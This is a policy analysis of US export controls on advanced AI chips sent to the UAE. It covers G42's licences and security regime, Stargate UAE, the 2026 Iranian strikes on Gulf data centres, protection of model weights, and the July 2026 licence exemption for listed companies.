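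| Operator of the computers | American companies, and presumably G42 for its own share | OpenAI and Oracle, according to the partners' launch announcement |
| Main users | Large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers | OpenAI, with services for the Emirati government and businesses |
| Owner of the chips | Depends on the operator | Not clear from public statements |

Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment company SoftBank are also partners in Stargate UAE.

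The owner of the chips determines which company's licence covers them. If Oracle imports and owns the chips, G42 is mainly a landlord, but if G42 owns them and rents them to OpenAI, G42 has to account for each one. G42 (2025) said its own chip approval that November would speed up Stargate UAE, which suggests that G42 might own at least some of the chips there.

If OpenAI serves its models from the Abu Dhabi campus, it will have to keep the model weights there. Although the operators are American, a G42 affiliate is responsible for the buildings, so OpenAI would need its own guards, or a specialist firm's, to reach RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3).

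By late 2026 there was no public report that any part of the campus was running. In May the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first chips had arrived in the country and the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). In August a Khazna executive said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)).

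The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and that everything beyond it was only planned. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) puts the first phase at 500 megawatts, but most other reports, and Khazna itself, put it at 200. The war with Iran will probably lead the UAE to spread the later phases over several sites.

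Combs (2025), in *UAE chip deal*, quotes an estimate by RAND's Lennart Heim that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 100,000 chips.

The first two buildings could therefore hold roughly as many chips as G42 would receive in a year under the draft deal.

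### The authorisations of November 2025

G42 had owned controlled American chips before. The Biden administration approved a sale to it in 2024 that included a sizable order of H100s, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024). In October 2025, the Trump administration approved tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips for the UAE, but only for American operators, which excluded G42 (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had repeatedly travelled to Washington that year to argue for more chips.

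On 19 November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a government-backed Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirms that this limit applies to each company. Business Recorder puts the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion, though prices vary.

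The table compares the approvals with the draft deal and with Microsoft's UAE licences, again counting each GB300 as 60,000 TPP.

| Permission | GB300s | Aggregate TPP | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
| G42's yearly share in the draft deal | 100,000 | 6 billion | 379,000 |
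| American companies' yearly share in the draft deal | 400,000 | 24 billion | 1.5 million |
| Microsoft's UAE licences to September 2025 | About 6,800 | 409 million | 25,800 |

G42's approval was about five times the size of all Microsoft's known licences for the country, but it covered only about a third of a year's supply under the draft deal. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. Humain's approval was small next to its plans. On the day of the approval, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it plans a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI.

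Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements. It said that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. BIS may have been explaining finished terms to the companies, or some terms may still have been open when Commerce announced the approvals. Either way, outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach, how often the companies must report, or whether BIS may inspect the sites.

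### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 addresses these requirements with what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of rules and technical controls for the parts of its data centres that hold American chips. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud division, Core42, said the RTE grew out of an intergovernmental assurance agreement the UAE had signed, and that the US government and Microsoft both heavily influenced its design, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

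Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to Semafor in 2024 and from G42 itself.

G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the data centres. This ban is stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which focused mainly on a person's employer, but it would not exclude an employee of another nationality whom Chinese intelligence had recruited. The public accounts do not explain how G42 screens customers. It might check only the company that signs the contract, or it might trace that company's owners through several countries, which would take much more work.

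G42 lists controls on who may enter the building and who may log in, and describes them as aligned with the "principles" of NIST 800-53. That is a much weaker claim than having passed a yearly outside assessment, which the Diffusion Rule would have required.

G42 keeps the AI servers physically separate from the security cameras and the cooling system, so an attacker who breaks into the cooling system cannot reach the servers from there. This addresses one of RAND's concerns. G42 built its newer sites with only Western hardware and removed Chinese parts from the older ones, including parts that were not plugged in. Its encryption follows FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, since superseded, for the hardware and software that encrypt data. The standard covers the quality of the encryption but not who holds the keys.

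**Monitoring of computing use.** G42 collects live measurements throughout its data centres. A sudden rise in computing use could show that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. The measurements are less useful against a barred customer who rents a modest number of chips for ordinary work. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, restricted-country companies can use up to 12 million TPP before an operator needs a licence:

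12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s.

That is fewer than three racks and about 0.6 per cent of the 35,000 chips approved for G42. A customer of that size would not stand out in the computing data, so G42 would have to catch it through screening.

G42 hired contractors that also work for the US Defense Department to attack its defences and look for gaps. In principle, this is the RTE's best feature, because a skilled attacker finds problems that a checklist misses. But G42 chose and paid the testers, and there is no public account of who they were, what they were allowed to try or what they found. Their work for the Defense Department does not mean that the department approved the site.

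In February 2026 G42 announced the Assurance Compute Framework, which would verify where its chips are and use cryptography to track what they are doing. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, called it a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters. Helberg was praising a planned system, since G42 had announced only its "intent to develop and implement" it.

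### What anyone outside G42 has confirmed

G42 said in November 2025 that the RTE was "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. Commerce did not mention the RTE in its statement the day before. BIS officials very probably examined it before they let G42 buy $1 billion of chips, and that is the best evidence in its favour. But the approval was also part of a much larger political and investment deal, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

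Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quotes a G42 spokesperson as saying the company had built its security to "meet and exceed license conditions". Outsiders cannot test that claim while the conditions are secret. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* suggests that customers ask for lists of administrators, service logs, records of how staff created the encryption keys, and proof that backups work. Customers could require this evidence by contract. BIS could also ask for it, and may already do so.

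Humain's security arrangements have received much less public attention than G42's, although the two companies got authorisation for the same number of chips on the same day.

### An American operator and a local operator compared

The draft deal would have put four-fifths of the chips under American operators, presumably because Washington trusts them more. The table compares a site that Microsoft runs with one that G42 runs under US conditions.

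| | Microsoft runs the site | G42 runs the site |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Microsoft hires, vets and dismisses them, within Emirati law | G42 does so, subject to any US conditions |
| Logs | Microsoft can keep a copy in the United States | G42 keeps them and BIS gets what the conditions require |
| Encryption keys | Microsoft or its customers can hold them outside the UAE | G42 or its customers decide where to hold them |
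| Who answers to BIS | An American company, with its headquarters and senior managers within reach of US courts | An Emirati company, which BIS can punish mainly by cutting off its chips |
| Influence of the host state | Pressure on local staff and suppliers | The UAE's national security adviser chairs the company |

The last row shows the biggest difference. An Emirati security service that wanted something from a Microsoft site would have to pressure an employee or get a court order, and Microsoft might find out and object. At G42, the request could come from the chairman, and background checks and access logs are a poor defence against the person in charge of the company that runs them.

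BIS has somewhat more influence over G42 than the table suggests. G42 has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, which US courts could reach. Its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, as well as the Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, according to The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* (2025). A serious breach would cost all of them money.

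Semafor describes software that G42 built on Microsoft's confidential computing, which lets customers use Azure without Microsoft being able to read their data. If a US court ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's files, Microsoft could supply only an encrypted version. This is attractive to an Emirati ministry, but it could also hide what a barred customer is doing from Microsoft, the American company that runs the servers. Microsoft would still see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it might have to rely on G42 to learn what the customer used them for.

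### The arguments for the deals

Supporters argue that American technology and rules are displacing Chinese suppliers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in 2023 that his company had to choose between the United States and China because "we cannot work with both sides" (Fortune). G42 then promised to stop using Chinese suppliers. Semafor's sources say it has removed Chinese parts from its older data centres, which would mean the American conditions have already had a practical effect. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for the chips.

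The effect could extend beyond the Gulf. Semafor's reporter argued that G42 would take American technology into emerging markets that are not profitable enough for Microsoft in the short term, and where Chinese companies might otherwise establish themselves. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman wrote that the deals would give American AI companies a secure, government-approved base for serving Asia and Africa. He also argued that the United States needs data centres in partner countries to stay ahead of China in total computing power. Those data centres help only if the United States can count on their chips in a crisis, which is more likely when American companies run them.

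The White House has demanded matching investment in American data centres. If the UAE pays for at least as much capacity in the United States as it builds at home, the campus does not have to come at the expense of American capacity. But this investment would not protect the model weights held in Abu Dhabi.

### The arguments against, and the replies

The most obvious objection to the deal is its scale. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that G42 alone might buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, and that the plan had raised fears of American hardware ending up in China. If just 1 per cent of 1 million H100s were lost or misused, those 10,000 chips would still amount to a powerful cluster.

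Supporters can reply that big AI systems are hard to smuggle. At 72 processors to a rack, 35,000 GB300s fill about 486 racks, which an inspector can count. They can also say that Washington first approved only a fraction of the total and could have waited to see how G42 behaved before approving more. That second argument became much weaker in July 2026, when BIS let G42 receive chips without a licence until April 2027. Al Kaissi called it inaccurate to suggest that G42 would now relax its security, and said the company would keep to the system it had designed.

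The second objection is G42's history. Much of its work with Chinese companies was in AI research, according to Fortune (2023). The promise to remove Chinese hardware is less reassuring as a result, because G42's staff and their former partners still know each other and what they worked on together. The UAE also remains close to China, its largest trading partner outside oil, with $81 billion of non-oil trade in 2023.

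Helberg told a congressional committee that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions involving China. He added that such concerns apply to most US partners, including Canada. The comparison is fair for trade, but the UAE, unlike most of those partners, is asking for hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year for a company that its national security adviser chairs.

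Semafor's reporter suggested that data centres in the United States might be at greater risk of a Chinese breach than those in the UAE, given how much work G42 had put into security. That is possible, since many commercial sites have no comparable security programme. But he relied on unnamed sources for what G42 had done, and his comparison leaves out the host government, which is a different kind of threat in Abu Dhabi.

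All these disagreements are harder to settle because the terms are secret. Much of the worry about diversion is probably overblown if the conditions include surprise inspections and a full customer list for BIS, but the critics have a strong case if the conditions consist mostly of a report G42 writes about itself.

### Publishing the requirements

In his memo, Soliman urged Commerce to publish the requirements and replace a "vague mandate" with a set timetable for delivering chips and common public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and keeping technology out of restricted countries. His main concern was that chipmakers and data-centre operators need certainty before they invest. Publication would also let Congress, journalists and AI developers compare what G42 promised with what it does.

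Officials have some reasons to keep the terms private. US law generally protects the information that companies submit for export licences, and details such as guard schedules or alarm thresholds would help an attacker. BIS may also want to ask more of one company than another without having to defend the difference in public.

These are good reasons to withhold a site plan but much weaker reasons to withhold the standard. BIS published requirements for guards, windowless halls, outside assessors and chip counts in January 2025, and nobody seems to have argued that this made data centres more vulnerable to theft. It could publish a common baseline for G42, Humain and any later applicant while keeping each site's specific measures confidential. A public baseline would also make it more awkward for a future administration to drop a requirement quietly during trade talks.

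### A data embassy

Even a strict published standard would leave the campus under Emirati law. One proposed way around this is a data embassy, a data centre whose contents are legally protected from the host country, much as an embassy's files are. Estonia set one up in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty so it could keep running its government systems if it lost its own data centres. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian part of the site without permission.

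In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft law that would extend the idea to private companies. It would allow foreign law to govern the data in designated Saudi data centres, under agreements with other governments. A similar agreement between the United States and the UAE could place model weights and customer records at the Abu Dhabi campus under US jurisdiction and bar Emirati police and courts from seizing them. There is no public sign that the two governments have made such an agreement.

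A data embassy would need a specific treaty, because ordinary diplomatic protection does not cover a commercial data centre. Even a real embassy stands on the host country's territory, and the host has agreed not to enter it. The treaty could also give BIS a standing right to inspect, which would be better than asking the local authorities each time.

At a site run by an American company, much of a treaty's effect would be to stop Emirati courts from ordering the company to hand over data. American courts can already order cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. The treaty would do more at a site run by G42, where it could bring the logs and customer records under American law for the first time.

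The UAE might well refuse that. According to Semafor, it built its own secure data centres largely because it saw the CLOUD Act as a threat to its control over sensitive data, such as a planned national DNA database. A workable treaty would probably have to cover only the rooms that hold American model weights and the chips that run them, and exclude Emirati government data. That separation would be difficult to maintain when an Emirati ministry wants to run an American model on its own records, which is one of the campus's purposes.

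A treaty also provides no physical protection. It would give an American company good legal grounds to refuse an Emirati official with a court order, and some diplomatic support if the official persisted. It would not stop a bribed technician from copying model weights, so the operator would still need the encryption, limits on outbound data and two-person approval that RAND recommends.

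## The 2026 war with Iran and the physical protection of Gulf data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two sites in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and damaged a third in Bahrain. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Guards, customer checks and outbound data limits protect against theft and unauthorised use, which were not Iran's aim.

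These were general cloud sites, and there is no public evidence that they held a frontier model's weights. AI data centres tend to be much larger and more expensive, which makes them easier and more tempting targets.

### What happened to Amazon's sites

AWS groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into at least three physically separate "availability zones". It has one region in the UAE and another in Bahrain.

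The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. At about 4.30 p.m. UAE time the next day, "objects" hit a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. Errors began in Bahrain the following morning. AWS first blamed a "localized power issue" and expected recovery to take many hours, according to the notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Later that day it confirmed that drone strikes had damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage in some cases.

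Banking apps and corporate services across the region went down. AWS told customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did.

| | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| First damage | Direct hits on two facilities | A strike close to one facility |
| Zones in trouble in early March | Two of three | One of three |
| Later losses | The third zone was also affected by September | A second zone failed in April, which took the region offline |
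| Data lost for good | Whatever customers kept only in one zone | Whatever customers kept only in the region |
| Amazon's plan | Replace equipment, with an update "in the coming months" | Another update in early 2027 |

The last two rows come from AWS notices of 15 September, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Amazon has not explained why the third UAE zone, which worked normally at first, needed repair by then. In November, Amazon's status feed still showed a major outage in both regions (Sentivel, *Is Amazon Web Services down?*).

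The April loss in Bahrain probably began with a strike on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack, and a source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran has claimed other hits that nobody has confirmed. Dubai's authorities denied that Iran had struck an Oracle data centre there, then acknowledged that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building (w.media, *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*).

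Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that the drones could easily hit a target as large as a data centre, and that Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely. In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies, including G42, as potential targets. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

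Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts some of the blame on Washington for making the sites "dual use" for the US military. If that is right, an operator's choice of customers affects its risk of attack. Screening customers for Chinese companies would not detect this risk, because it comes from serving the Pentagon.

### Why guards and backup zones were not enough

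AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that AWS uses guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep out intruders. Badge checks and staff vetting do not stop a drone either. A locked cage inside the building is even less use, because a fire or a power cut affects the servers inside it too.

AWS's main protection against disasters is its system of separate zones, which works well if accidents are independent. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fire in a given month. The chance of losing at least two is then:

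3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000.

An enemy can choose to attack a second zone after hitting the first. If the first loss makes a second one 50 per cent likely, the chance of losing at least two rises 50-fold, to about 1.5 per cent. AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly, and a weapon that can reach one can usually reach them all. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

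### Protection against missiles and drones

The UAE is considering spreading the later phases of its 5-gigawatt campus around the country. If the capacity were split among ten 500-megawatt sites, one successful strike could disable at most a tenth of it, though the sites would still be within Iran's range. Each site would need its own guards and vetted staff and, if every site served the same model, at least one copy of its weights. The extra copies would make the model easier to steal, and RAND's SL3 calls for keeping weights in a few central stores.

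Burying data halls protects them better but costs more. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials are considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. A buried hall still needs power lines and a way to release heat, so some vulnerable equipment has to stay near the surface.

Backup power and cooling help if an attack damages only the outside supply. They did not keep the first UAE site running, because the fire department shut off the generators as well as the mains. Backup equipment probably needs to be far enough from the main hall for firefighters to leave it running. Keeping spare parts on site can shorten repairs.

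Nets and jamming equipment are the cheaper defences against drones, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Interceptors cost much more, and a private operator would normally depend on the host country's armed forces to use them. Iran had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE by mid-September. If air defences had stopped 99 per cent of them, at least 28 would still have got through. Even a successful interception can drop debris on a data centre, as one did on the Oracle building.

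Of the measures customers took in 2026, moving work to another region most clearly worked, but they had to do it in time. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first strike and the loss of the region. After that, the database company MongoDB told its customers that they could not recover data stored only there (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*).

Gulf laws that require companies to keep sensitive data in the country make it harder to move that data abroad early. The UAE let some organisations send data abroad while Amazon worked on repairs. According to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests that Gulf states keep copies of critical data outside the Middle East, under their own legal control.

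### Weights and chips in a damaged building

An operator cannot vet the firefighters who enter a burning data centre, and salvage crews and repair contractors follow them. The SL5 draft requires vetted staff to escort every visitor, which is hard to do if the operator has evacuated those staff. At the first UAE site, AWS also had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, so for a time it did not fully control its own building.

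Amazon has not said publicly who guarded its damaged buildings, how it handled the encryption keys, or whether it accounted for every drive. No theft from the sites has come to light, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, since the owner of a drive may never find out that it was copied.

A developer with weights at such a site should plan to make them unreadable, because it has other copies and does not need to rescue this one. It could do so roughly as follows:

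1. The weights on the drives are encrypted, and the master key stays in another country.
2. A server has to request the key whenever it starts, and the developer can refuse once an attack looks likely.
3. Running servers erase the decrypted weights from memory on command or if they lose contact with the key system for a set time.
4. If the power fails first, ordinary memory loses its contents, usually within seconds or minutes, and only the encrypted copy remains.

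A power cut therefore tends to protect the weights, although it stops the service. Seizure of a working site is more dangerous, because the servers still hold readable weights. Someone who could read the memory might need only 13 minutes to copy them, as in the earlier example. A 10-minute time limit in step 3 might just prevent the theft, but an hour would be far too long. However, a short limit would also stop the service whenever a cable failed, which is more likely in a war. Confidential computing and tamper detection would give the developer more time.

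Customer data needs separate keys and a different plan. If an operator destroys the only key to a bank's only copy of its records, the bank loses those records just as it would if a missile had destroyed them.

After an attack, the operator still has to account for the chips by comparing what the salvage crews find with a list of serial numbers stored elsewhere. A missing rack is easy to overlook in a burnt hall, and a dishonest contractor could report working chips as destroyed and sell them. To prevent this, the operator could demand the remains of every chip it writes off, and have two people from different employers witness the disposal of damaged chips and drives.

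The host government might also requisition a site for its own war effort, though nobody has reported this in the Gulf. The developer could still withdraw its keys, but the operator would lose the chips, and the US government might not want to punish an ally during a war.

### How insurers, operators and governments responded

Standard commercial insurance policies usually exclude war damage, and many Gulf businesses had dropped separate war cover to save money, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Within weeks of the first strikes, war cover was expensive and scarce.

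| | Before the war | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price of $100 million of war and terrorism cover | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Most cover available for one data centre | $3 billion | About $100 million |
| Yearly price of war cover for Gulf property, as a share of its value | Well under 1% | 6% to 8% |

The first two rows are figures from the insurance broker Aon, reported in Money.bg's *Военните застраховки в Близкия Изток поскъпнаха с 1900%*. The third is an estimate by an analyst at S&P Global Ratings.

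The limit on insurance cover is a bigger problem for AI sites than the price. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, so the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE might be worth around $10 billion. A $100 million policy would cover 1 per cent of that. The owners would bear almost all the risk themselves, which gives them a strong reason to pay for better protection.

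Operators have mostly carried on building. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. G42 and Humain said they would harden their sites but gave no details. EnterpriseAM quotes Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant, as saying that the boards of several international developers have become more cautious about further investment in the region. By mid-September OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, though it is unclear whether the war was the reason.

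The UAE has responded mainly by reviewing its campus, including plans for air defences. G42 says work is progressing as planned and the project's specifics are under continuous review. The US government has not announced any new duty to protect Gulf data centres from attack. In July it made chip exports to the UAE easier, partly because of the country's support in the war.

### US security requirements and military attack

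No published US security requirement for foreign data centres appears to cover missiles, drones or air defence. The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced and has since been repealed, came closest by setting building standards and requiring procedures against the seizure of chips. The unpublished licence conditions for Microsoft, G42 and Humain could address military attack, but nobody has reported that they do.

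This is partly logical, since a barred customer can't use a destroyed chip. An American regulator is also badly placed to tell the UAE where to put its interceptors. Neither reason explains why there is no published rule for the aftermath of an attack, when chips and drives could go missing. BIS could require a tested plan for withdrawing keys and counting hardware after an attack, which would cost far less than building a data centre underground.

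### Whether to keep frontier weights in the Gulf

Public debate since March has focused on data centres in general, with little attention to model weights. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls data centres "soft targets" that are hard to protect against drones. Even before the war, he opposed building American AI sites in the Middle East because he thought it would make the United States too dependent on other countries for something vital to its economy and security. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, says that putting infrastructure that must always run in such a volatile region is a real risk.

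Supporters answer that the Gulf still offers cheap power, modern buildings, plenty of capital and access to advanced chips. Improving defences there might also be cheaper and faster than starting again elsewhere. In April the head of AWS, Matt Garman, said he was still "extremely bullish" about the company's partnerships in the region, although Amazon has a commercial interest in sounding confident.

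For weights, the case for the Gulf is weaker. Cloud companies like to be near their customers because distance causes delay, but this matters little for a model that takes seconds to write an answer. Frankfurt is about 5,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second:

10,000 km there and back ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.05 seconds.

Real cables take a longer route, but the delay would still be small. A better argument for local weights is that Emirati ministries may not be allowed to send their data abroad. A local copy would also keep working if the war cut the undersea cables, unless the servers erase the weights whenever they lose contact with a key system abroad. Without that precaution, the weights are much less safe in a seized building.

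The main danger to model weights is that someone copies them during an evacuation or seizure, both of which war makes more likely. Destruction matters less, since the developer keeps other copies. The case for keeping the newest weights out of the Gulf therefore looks stronger than the case against building there at all. A developer could run an older or less capable model in Abu Dhabi and serve its best one from Europe. The UAE would probably object, because Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models.

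## The licence exemption for eight American companies in the UAE, July 2026

On 10 July 2026, four months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, BIS allowed eight American companies to bring advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence. The exemption also covered the Emirati government and, until April 2027, G42 and its cloud company Core42. Individual licences had been the US government's main way to impose security requirements on a site in the UAE, as it had done with Microsoft. The July rule removed the need for these licences and added no security standard of its own.

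### From Group D to Group A:5

The UAE had been in two of the EAR's groups for countries of concern, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missiles. An American company needed a licence even to show a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati trade fair. BIS took the UAE out of both groups and added it to A:5, a group of NATO countries and other allies. According to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the UAE is the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on which goods to control. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

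Most of the new freedom concerns goods other than chips, more of which can now be shipped under licence exceptions (standing permissions with conditions). The most important exception is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, satellites and industrial equipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that companies using STA must meet detailed certification, notification and record-keeping conditions. The rule in the Federal Register mentions thermal imaging cameras as security equipment that the eight companies can now import under STA for their data centres, but it does not require the companies to install them.

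BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. Each of those applications would also have given BIS a chance to set conditions. The rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period, so cloud companies and their critics had no formal opportunity to ask what its terms meant for rented computing power.

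### Why most buyers still need a chip licence

Moving the UAE to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it in two ways. For less powerful chips, it amended the regulations to name the UAE. For the most powerful chips, which matter most to a large AI site, it left the regulations unchanged and relied on one clause of the Diffusion Rule, which it had promised to rescind. That clause required a licence worldwide, and BIS said in the preamble to the July rule that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE.

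The exemption's legal basis was also a little weak for shipments worth billions of dollars. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out that BIS did not write the exemption into the clause on the most powerful chips. It appears only in the preamble and in the new list of approved entities, which refers back to that clause. Still, BIS was very unlikely to punish Microsoft for relying on those passages.

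The list has three parts:

| | Who is approved | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government | Its agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| American companies | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Emirati companies | G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |

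The government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or to its agencies' contractors and grantees. A ministry can receive chips for its own server room, but a contractor cannot use the exemption to receive them on the ministry's behalf. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need a licence to install its own chips in the UAE.

All subsidiaries of the American companies are approved, but only one G42 subsidiary is listed. Khazna, the G42 affiliate constructing the first buildings of Stargate UAE, is not on the list. It probably doesn't need approval to house another company's servers, but it could not import servers for itself.

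BIS approved companies without approving particular buildings. Under the Diffusion Rule, a validated company would have had to give 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new location. The July rule requires no such notice. It also sets no limit on quantity, although eight months earlier the Commerce Department had capped G42's purchases at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. For now, G42's main limits are money, electricity and how many chips Nvidia will sell it.

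### One Oracle site, two customers

The exemption applies only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are approved entities. The EAR define the ultimate consignee as the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user as the person abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. These definitions suit a machine tool, which usually has one owner and one factory, better than a cloud data centre, where one company holds the chips and hundreds of others may use them.

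If Oracle's Emirati subsidiary imports 10,000 GB300s, installs them in Abu Dhabi and rents them all to OpenAI, the subsidiary is the ultimate consignee. The end user is Oracle, OpenAI or both. Both companies are on the list, so the shipment needs no licence. ChatGPT's users presumably don't count as end users of the chips, because otherwise no public service could qualify.

A year later, OpenAI might give up 1,000 of the chips and Oracle might rent them to a local bank that is not on the list. The EAR treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, which can require its own licence even if the chips stay where they are. Oracle would therefore need to know whether the bank is an end user, which the rule does not specify.

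Oracle has a good argument that it is not. The bank never receives a chip, and BIS's earlier advice on selling computing capacity, which WilmerHale quotes, was based on that point. The exemption's apparent purpose also supports Oracle's argument. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle make money by renting computers to other companies, so an exemption that ended when they took on their first unlisted customer would be of little use to them.

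On the other side, the word "all" suggests that BIS wanted exporters to look beyond the company that signs for the delivery. In ordinary language, whoever decides what a chip computes is using it. BIS has also used the phrase "remote end user". According to Holland & Knight, BIS claimed in November that an older control on chips "for" a restricted-country company had always covered data centres where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS was interpreting different words in a different part of the regulations, but if it applied the same threshold to the UAE list, the answer would depend on whether the bank had contracted for more than half of the computing power.

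| What the bank does | Does the exemption still apply? |
|---|---|
| Sends questions to an OpenAI model at the site | Almost certainly |
| Rents 1,000 of the 10,000 chips | Probably, though the rule does not address it |
| Rents 6,000 of them | Doubtful |
| Has Oracle put the servers in the bank's own building | Probably not, because the bank may then be the recipient |

Oracle could ask BIS for its view, or the bank could apply to join the list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to check that the consignee and all end users are approved for the authorisation they are claiming. Oracle might reasonably rely on the narrow reading for a few hundred chips, but it would be wise to get a written answer before renting out most of the site.

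A purchaser of chips also seems not to need approval, because the test mentions only the consignee and the end users. For STA, the list states this explicitly. An unlisted Emirati investor could then finance servers that Oracle receives and runs. A Chinese investor could not safely do so because, according to Holland & Knight, BIS holds that the control on chips "for" restricted-country companies also applies when one of them is the purchaser, directly or indirectly.

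### What still binds a company without a licence

The remaining duties mostly cover who uses the chips and for what purpose. They include very little about guarding the building or protecting model weights.

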